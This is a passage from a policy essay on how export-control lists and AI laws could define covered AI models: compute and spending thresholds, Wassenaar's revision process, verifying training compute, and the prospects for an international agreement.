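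A $1 billion spending threshold is easier to audit than a threshold of 10²⁶ operations, but Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample text still depends on the label "AI". It covers research aimed at building models that perform "a wide range of intellectual tasks" at or above a typical human level. Replacing this with "spending on fitting parameters to data" would also cover a retailer that spent $1 billion on its recommendation system, and perhaps a carmaker working on self-driving cars. The comparison with human performance excludes these companies, so removing it would make the rule broader than Ball and Ramakrishnan intend.

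Of the eight cases, the rule would reliably reach only the frontier model. The company that made the distilled model probably spends far less than $1 billion, as do many suppliers of drone software and hiring tools. Ball and Ramakrishnan deliberately leave narrow systems out of their proposal. They also concede that if dangerous abilities spread to many smaller developers, regulating the largest companies may not be enough, and say they don't have a very good answer.

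They are less worried about companies splitting their spending between subsidiaries, because courts and banking regulators can already treat linked companies as one. This kind of evasion would also be easy to notice with so few companies at the frontier. That seems right for domestic law, but a spending test on an export list would have the same weakness as California's revenue test.

### Combining several measures

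Several proposals use more than one number. The last version of SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, applied to models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and cost at least $100 million in compute to train. Legislators added the cost condition so that the bill would not cover ever more models as computing got cheaper. Heim and Koessler estimate that 10²⁶ operations cost about $70 million. At that price, $100 million would buy about 1.4 × 10²⁶ operations, so the cost condition was already the stricter one. Each fall in prices would have further raised the number of operations a model could use before the bill covered it, even if a cheaper model was just as dangerous.

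Ball and Ramakrishnan also suggest mixed triggers. A law could cover any company that has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, or only those that also spend a certain amount each year. Requiring both conditions exempts more companies, but it lets a company avoid the law by staying below either threshold. Chipmakers found this with the first US chip rule, which covered only chips that exceeded thresholds for both processing power and link speed.

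A regulator could also combine several test scores into an index, as Hooker recommends. *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (2026) examines the choice between combined and separate scores for the accuracy rules in the EU's AI Act. An index needs only one threshold instead of one for each score. But it can hide which aspects of performance the developer prioritized, while separate scores make this visible.

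An average score can be seriously misleading about dangerous abilities. Suppose an index gives equal weight to hacking, biology and general knowledge, with a limit of 60. A specialised biological model that scores 0, 95 and 10 has an average of 35 and falls outside the rule, while an ordinary assistant that scores 60, 60 and 70 has an average of 63 and is covered. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) warns that specialised systems may be dangerous in one field despite poor results on general tests. A separate limit of 90 for each ability would cover the biological model and leave out the assistant.

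Separate limits have a cost as well. If a regulator uses ten independent tests and each wrongly flags 5 per cent of harmless models, the share of harmless models that fail at least one is:

1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40

Heim and Koessler advise using the measures one after another, which avoids some of these problems. The parameter entry, with a lower threshold, could decide which models officials test, and the intrusion entry could decide which of those need a licence. A developer would then gain nothing by avoiding the test. The clause on models trained mainly on a covered model's answers is too broad for a licence requirement, but it would be more tolerable here because it would lead only to a test. Testing the ten-billion-weight model with ten attempts of 100 million tokens each would take about 2 × 10¹⁹ operations, or roughly 45 hours on one A100 at 40 per cent of its rated speed.

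## Who could agree on such a list, measure against it and keep it current?

Governments would need far longer to agree on a reference network, the number of attempts and the pass mark than the test would take to run. *Revising Export Control Lists* (2018), a study of how the regimes work, reports that a change can take anywhere from days for a national or regional list to years for a multilateral one.

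### How Wassenaar changes its lists

A change to the list begins when a member government sends the others a proposal. An Experts Group works on the wording, and the Plenary of all 42 members decides at a meeting in Vienna, usually in December. According to the Wassenaar Arrangement's *About Us* page, the members take every decision by consensus and keep their discussions confidential. Outsiders can see the adopted text but not the proposals that failed or who opposed them, so it is hard to tell what became of the American proposal on geospatial software.

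*Revising Export Control Lists* describes the experts as "constructing the item as they debate it", rather than simply deciding whether it is military. Its example is the head-up display, which shows flight data in a pilot's line of sight. The experts have to find a size, material or other property that separates displays made specially for fighter jets, which are clearly military, from those on open sale for civil aircraft, which probably aren't. Each government has commercial and political reasons to prefer one property to another. A proposal on AI models would start the same argument over training compute, parameter counts and test scores.

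Many proposals fail even in a good year. In 2019, members of the Wassenaar Arrangement considered 102 proposals and agreed on about 52 per cent of them, according to the organisation's slides.

Russia has made agreement harder since its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. SIPRI's *Dual-use and arms trade controls*, a chapter summary from the Stockholm peace research institute's yearbook, reports that a Russian veto kept several additions off the list in 2025. Russia presumably has little wish to restrict technology it is trying to buy. But it doesn't block everything. The Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025) records updates that year to entries on lasers, imaging sensors and cameras, seabed surveying equipment, parachutes and ceramic composites, besides the removals described earlier. It doesn't mention AI chips or models. The members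 were due to meet again in December 2026, but no results had appeared by 5 December.

A few countries bring agreed entries into their own law automatically. Privacy International's *A guide to the Wassenaar Arrangement* cites Israel, whose law refers to the Wassenaar list "as periodically updated". The EU instead has to issue a new regulation, and Expertise France, a French public agency for technical cooperation, points out that this means translating the text into 24 languages. Translation can introduce mistakes, and the list is useful only if it is precise. In 2026 the European Commission had to correct versions of the list in other languages, although the English version was right.

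The changes of December 2025 took effect in the EU on 20 November 2026, 351 days after the plenary ended. A working party of EU governments took up the EU's update on 27 January and a revised version on 21 April, according to the Austrian Parliament's *2026 Update of the EU Dual Use Control List* (2026). The Commission adopted the regulation on 14 September, and the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member governments, then had two months to object.

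### Adopting the same entries without Russia

If Russia won't accept an entry, the governments that want it can each adopt it nationally. In September 2024 the United States added controls on quantum computers and some chipmaking equipment, among other things, and waived the licence requirement for many exports to countries that had adopted equivalent controls. That gave its allies a commercial reason to copy the text. SIPRI reports that a growing number of states, and the EU, have adopted controls on items that members had proposed and discussed within Wassenaar. These governments can still use the Experts Group to work out a common text, even when the Plenary can't adopt it.

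The EU needed a legal basis for this. Its dual-use regulation lets the Commission add items in line with commitments that member states "have accepted as members of" the regimes, which most readers would have taken to mean commitments agreed by the whole regime. In May 2025 the member states told the Commission that they had all accepted further commitments, "also as members of the Wassenaar Arrangement". The explanatory memorandum to the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/... of 8.9.2025* (2025) treats these as sufficient even though they were not yet on the Wassenaar list. This is a generous reading because it turns an agreement among some of the members into a commitment under the regime. Hogan Lovells' *EU updates dual-use control list* notes that the 2025 update was the first to include items on this basis. The Brussels Times reports that the September 2026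 update, which brought in the chip entries described earlier, did the same.

A single member state can put an item on its national list before it reaches the common EU list. The Commission publishes a compilation of the national lists. As Global Sanctions explains, any other member state may then require a licence to export an item on one of those lists, so several countries can in effect use an entry that one of them drafted.

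When states adopt entries nationally, the numbers can diverge, as they did when Britain kept the condition on chip links that the United States had dropped. National adoption also works only if the group includes the main suppliers. It largely does for the most advanced chips, because American companies design most of them and the machines for making them come mainly from the Netherlands, Japan and the United States. It does not for AI models, because the best open-weight models are Chinese and China belongs neither to Wassenaar nor to the group of states copying its unadopted entries. Wassenaar's criteria for listing an item include whether buyers can get it elsewhere, which would count strongly against an entry for model weights.

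China's draft catalogue and the American entry for weights used the same figure, 10²⁶ operations. The two governments might therefore agree on a number fairly easily, but each wants it mainly to keep technology from others, including each other. In the interview carried by 新华网, the Chinese commerce ministry's spokesperson also promised easier exports for joint work among members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China proposed.

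### Classifying a model

The exporter, not the government, normally decides first whether a product is on the list. Officials could hardly do this themselves, because someone has to assess even the goods that turn out to need no dual-use authorisation. In 2024 EU countries authorised dual-use exports worth €77.6 billion, or only 3 per cent of the goods the EU sold abroad, according to the European Commission's *Report highlights EU's continued efforts to improve effective control of exports* (2026).

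For a physical product, the exporter finds the likely category, compares the data sheet with the entry and reads the notes. The EU provides a table to help companies find the right entry number, though AEB warns that it has no legal force. An exporter who is still unsure can ask the authorities for a ruling before applying for a licence. American regulations give officials 14 days to reply, though answers may take longer. Under China's draft, exporters can also consult the ministries.

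A model has no data sheet that anyone has to trust. The parameter count is in the file, but the developer has to work out the training compute, and there are two common ways to do it. Suppose a company trained a model on 20,000 H200 chips for 100 days, at 40 per cent of their rated speed:

20,000 × (3.96 × 10¹⁴ per second) × (8.64 × 10⁶ seconds) ≈ 6.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP

It can also start from the model. If 400 billion weights were active for each token and the training text had 28.5 trillion tokens, the rule of thumb gives:

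6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (2.85 × 10¹³) ≈ 6.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP

The agreement between the two is useful evidence because the figures come from different records. The company that owns the data centre can confirm the 48 million chip-hours from its own bills. It usually can't confirm the 40 per cent, which matters here because at 60 per cent the total would be just above 10²⁶.

The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 accept either method and allow an error of up to 30 per cent. That is reasonable for a duty to notify but too loose for a licence, because a developer who honestly reported 8 × 10²⁵ operations might have used 1.04 × 10²⁶. A control-list entry would have to specify one method, as the entry for carbon fibre specifies a test, and state which way to round.

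#### What records would prove the count

To check the figure, an inspector would need the log of which chips ran which job and when, the model's design, the number of training tokens, and the same information for every later round of training. The inspector would also need to confirm that the log belongs to the model being exported. A developer could make this possible by recording a hash, a short code calculated from the weights file that changes if even one weight does. Customs officers or a laboratory could then recalculate the hash from the exported file and compare it with the recorded one.

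Logs can be false. Al Ramiah and colleagues propose reviewing compute logs alongside audits of the chip supply chain, and compare this with tax audits, which also check a taxpayer's figures against other people's records. Officials could also repeat a short stretch of the training, from one saved copy of the model to the next, to see whether they get nearly the same weights. At Heim and Koessler's price of about $70 million for 10²⁶ operations, repeating a thousandth of the run above would cost roughly $48,000. This check would expose an invented log, but officials would also need the data centre's records to detect a further training run that the developer had left out.

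Exporters would need guidance on how an entry on training compute applies to harder cases, such as restarted runs and synthetic training data. The Missile Technology Control Regime has a public, illustrated handbook that explains the items on its list. The handbooks of the Nuclear Suppliers Group and the Australia Group are for officials only, according to *Revising Export Control Lists*. A public handbook of worked examples would probably help exporters more than a longer definition.

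#### When the customer trains the model further

A ruling on a thermal camera stays valid as long as the maker sells the same camera, but a developer may change a model's weights every few weeks, and each change alters the hash. Officials would have to decide how large a change makes the model a new item. Otherwise, companies would have to request a new ruling after every update.

Customers also change models. Suppose a developer uses 9 × 10²⁵ operations to train a model, which is below the limit, and sells the weights to a company abroad that uses another 1.5 × 10²⁵ to train it further. If the entry counts all the training, as the draft parameter entry does, the total of 1.05 × 10²⁶ makes the model a listed item. American rules can apply when a foreign owner sends a product on to a third country, so the customer may need a licence to do that, but it can't tell without knowing how many operations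 the developer used. A rule of this kind would have to require the seller to pass on the compute record with the weights.

Under the Commission's guidelines, by contrast, a company that modifies somebody else's general-purpose model takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. In this example a third is 3 × 10²⁵, so the customer would have no new duties. This rule is much easier to comply with, because most fine-tuning uses a tiny fraction of the original compute. It is less suitable for export control, where a small amount of training can turn a civilian detector into a military one. No way of counting operations solves that problem, so the licence has to deal with it, for example by forbidding the customer to retrain the model for military use or to pass it on. Officials would then have to check whether the customer had complied.

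### Who can change the number, and how fast

Every threshold for AI will need revising, and the existing rules give that job to very different people.

| Threshold | Who changes it | Who can stop the change | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wassenaar list | The 42 members | Any one member | Once a year, followed by national law |
| EU AI Act | European Commission, by delegated act | Parliament or Council, within three months, or six if they extend the period | At any time |
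| California SB 53 | The legislature, after yearly advice from the Department of Technology | Either house, or the governor | When a new bill passes |
| China's export catalogue | Commerce and science ministries | No legislature | At any time |

The yearly cycle is too slow for a number meant to mark a fixed level of ability. Suppose a government had proposed a limit of 10²⁶ operations to Wassenaar in March 2025, the members had adopted it that December, and the EU had put it into force in November 2026. If training methods had improved 2.5-fold a year, as Moonshot reports for its own models, the same ability would by then have needed far less compute:

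10²⁶ ÷ 2.5^(20/12) ≈ 2.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP

The limit would have been more than four times too high on the day it took effect in Europe. Wassenaar could still manage a limit that only has to rise as the largest models get larger, because raising it late would lead to some unnecessary licences rather than uncontrolled exports.

The AI Act lets the Commission change the 10²⁵ threshold or add benchmarks as technology develops. The Commission does this through delegated acts, which Parliament and the Council can object to but don't have to vote for. The EU has a good record with this method in export control. The Commission issued seven delegated acts under the dual-use regulation between September 2021 and December 2025, six of which updated the list of items, according to its *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026). In export control, though, the Commission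 can only follow commitments that the member states have accepted within the regimes. Under the AI Act it can act on its own assessment, so it can move faster but is more exposed to lobbying over the threshold.

California's method is slower and more open. From 1 January 2027, the Department of Technology must advise the legislature every year on whether to change the definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer. It must prefer definitions that a developer can apply before training begins and that outsiders can verify. These criteria are sensible and close to Wassenaar's demand for a clear and objective specification. But the definitions don't change until legislators pass a bill, which they may not prioritize.

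China's ministries can move fastest. They have revised their catalogue several times since 2001, and in October 2026 the duty to register exports began on the day they published the draft. Companies there have a current catalogue but little protection against sudden changes. Even exports already under way that day had to be registered, according to 新华网.

Sudden changes to a limit are a problem in any country, because a large training run takes months to plan and carry out. A developer who plans a run in January to stay just below the limit could finish it in May above a new, lower one. That may be acceptable if the developer then has to test the model. If the developer instead needs a licence, which could close its foreign market, the rule needs a transition period. Lowering the limit also has no effect on weights that customers abroad already have.

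### Wassenaar as a model for an AI agreement

People who want an international agreement on AI often cite Wassenaar as a precedent. Al Ramiah and colleagues list it alongside the treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons as evidence that states can govern dangerous technologies together. It has some value as a precedent, because governments that distrust one another have maintained a shared, detailed technical list for thirty years, exporters know how to use it, and its members can still agree to update the entry on cameras.

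Wassenaar has no inspectors and no penalties. Members only report some of their sales and refusals to one another every six months. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation points out that it also lacks the "no undercut" rule of its predecessor, CoCom, so one member may approve a sale that another has just refused. The regime depends on members having similar aims and has few ways to deal with a member that doesn't share them.

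Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024), in *Governing dual-use technologies*, compared Wassenaar with arrangements for nuclear energy, American and Russian nuclear arsenals, chemical weapons and biological weapons. Their main lesson for AI is that an agreement needs verification. The Biological Weapons Convention had no means of verification, and the Soviet Union ran a secret weapons programme until defectors exposed it. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) can inspect nuclear sites and report violations to the UN Security Council.

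Nuclear inspections can miss hidden work. Wasil and colleagues recount that an Iranian opposition group revealed Iran's secret nuclear work in 2002, and the agency's inspectors confirmed it afterwards. Companies' secrets are another obstacle. The United States rejected a proposal for verifying the Biological Weapons Convention partly because inspectors might learn them. AI developers would surely raise the same objection about training logs, which show how they built their models.

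A more basic problem is that an export list applies when something crosses a border, and selling access to a model that stays in its home country may not count as an export. Wassenaar could slow the spread of weights and chips, but governments could not use it to find out what others were training, as a limit on development would require.

The better precedent may be nuclear export control, where the Nuclear Suppliers Group's trigger list defines the equipment and the IAEA applies the safeguards required for its export, so neither body has to do both jobs. An AI agreement could similarly use a Wassenaar-style entry to specify which chips or data centres are open to inspection. Chips suit this better than models do because inspectors can count them and hardware is harder to copy than a file. The difficult part would be persuading the United States and China to admit the inspectors, and a well-drafted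 entry would do very little to help with that.

A domestic regulator could use the same drafting method without this diplomacy. California or the EU could write an entry with a threshold, a test method and exclusions, and revise it without Russia's agreement. Unlike Wassenaar, either could demand training logs, send auditors and fine a company that lied. Several of Wassenaar's criteria would no longer matter, including whether a foreign buyer can get the same thing elsewhere. The regulator would have no reason to copy the exemption for published software, because it can require a test before the developer publishes the weights.
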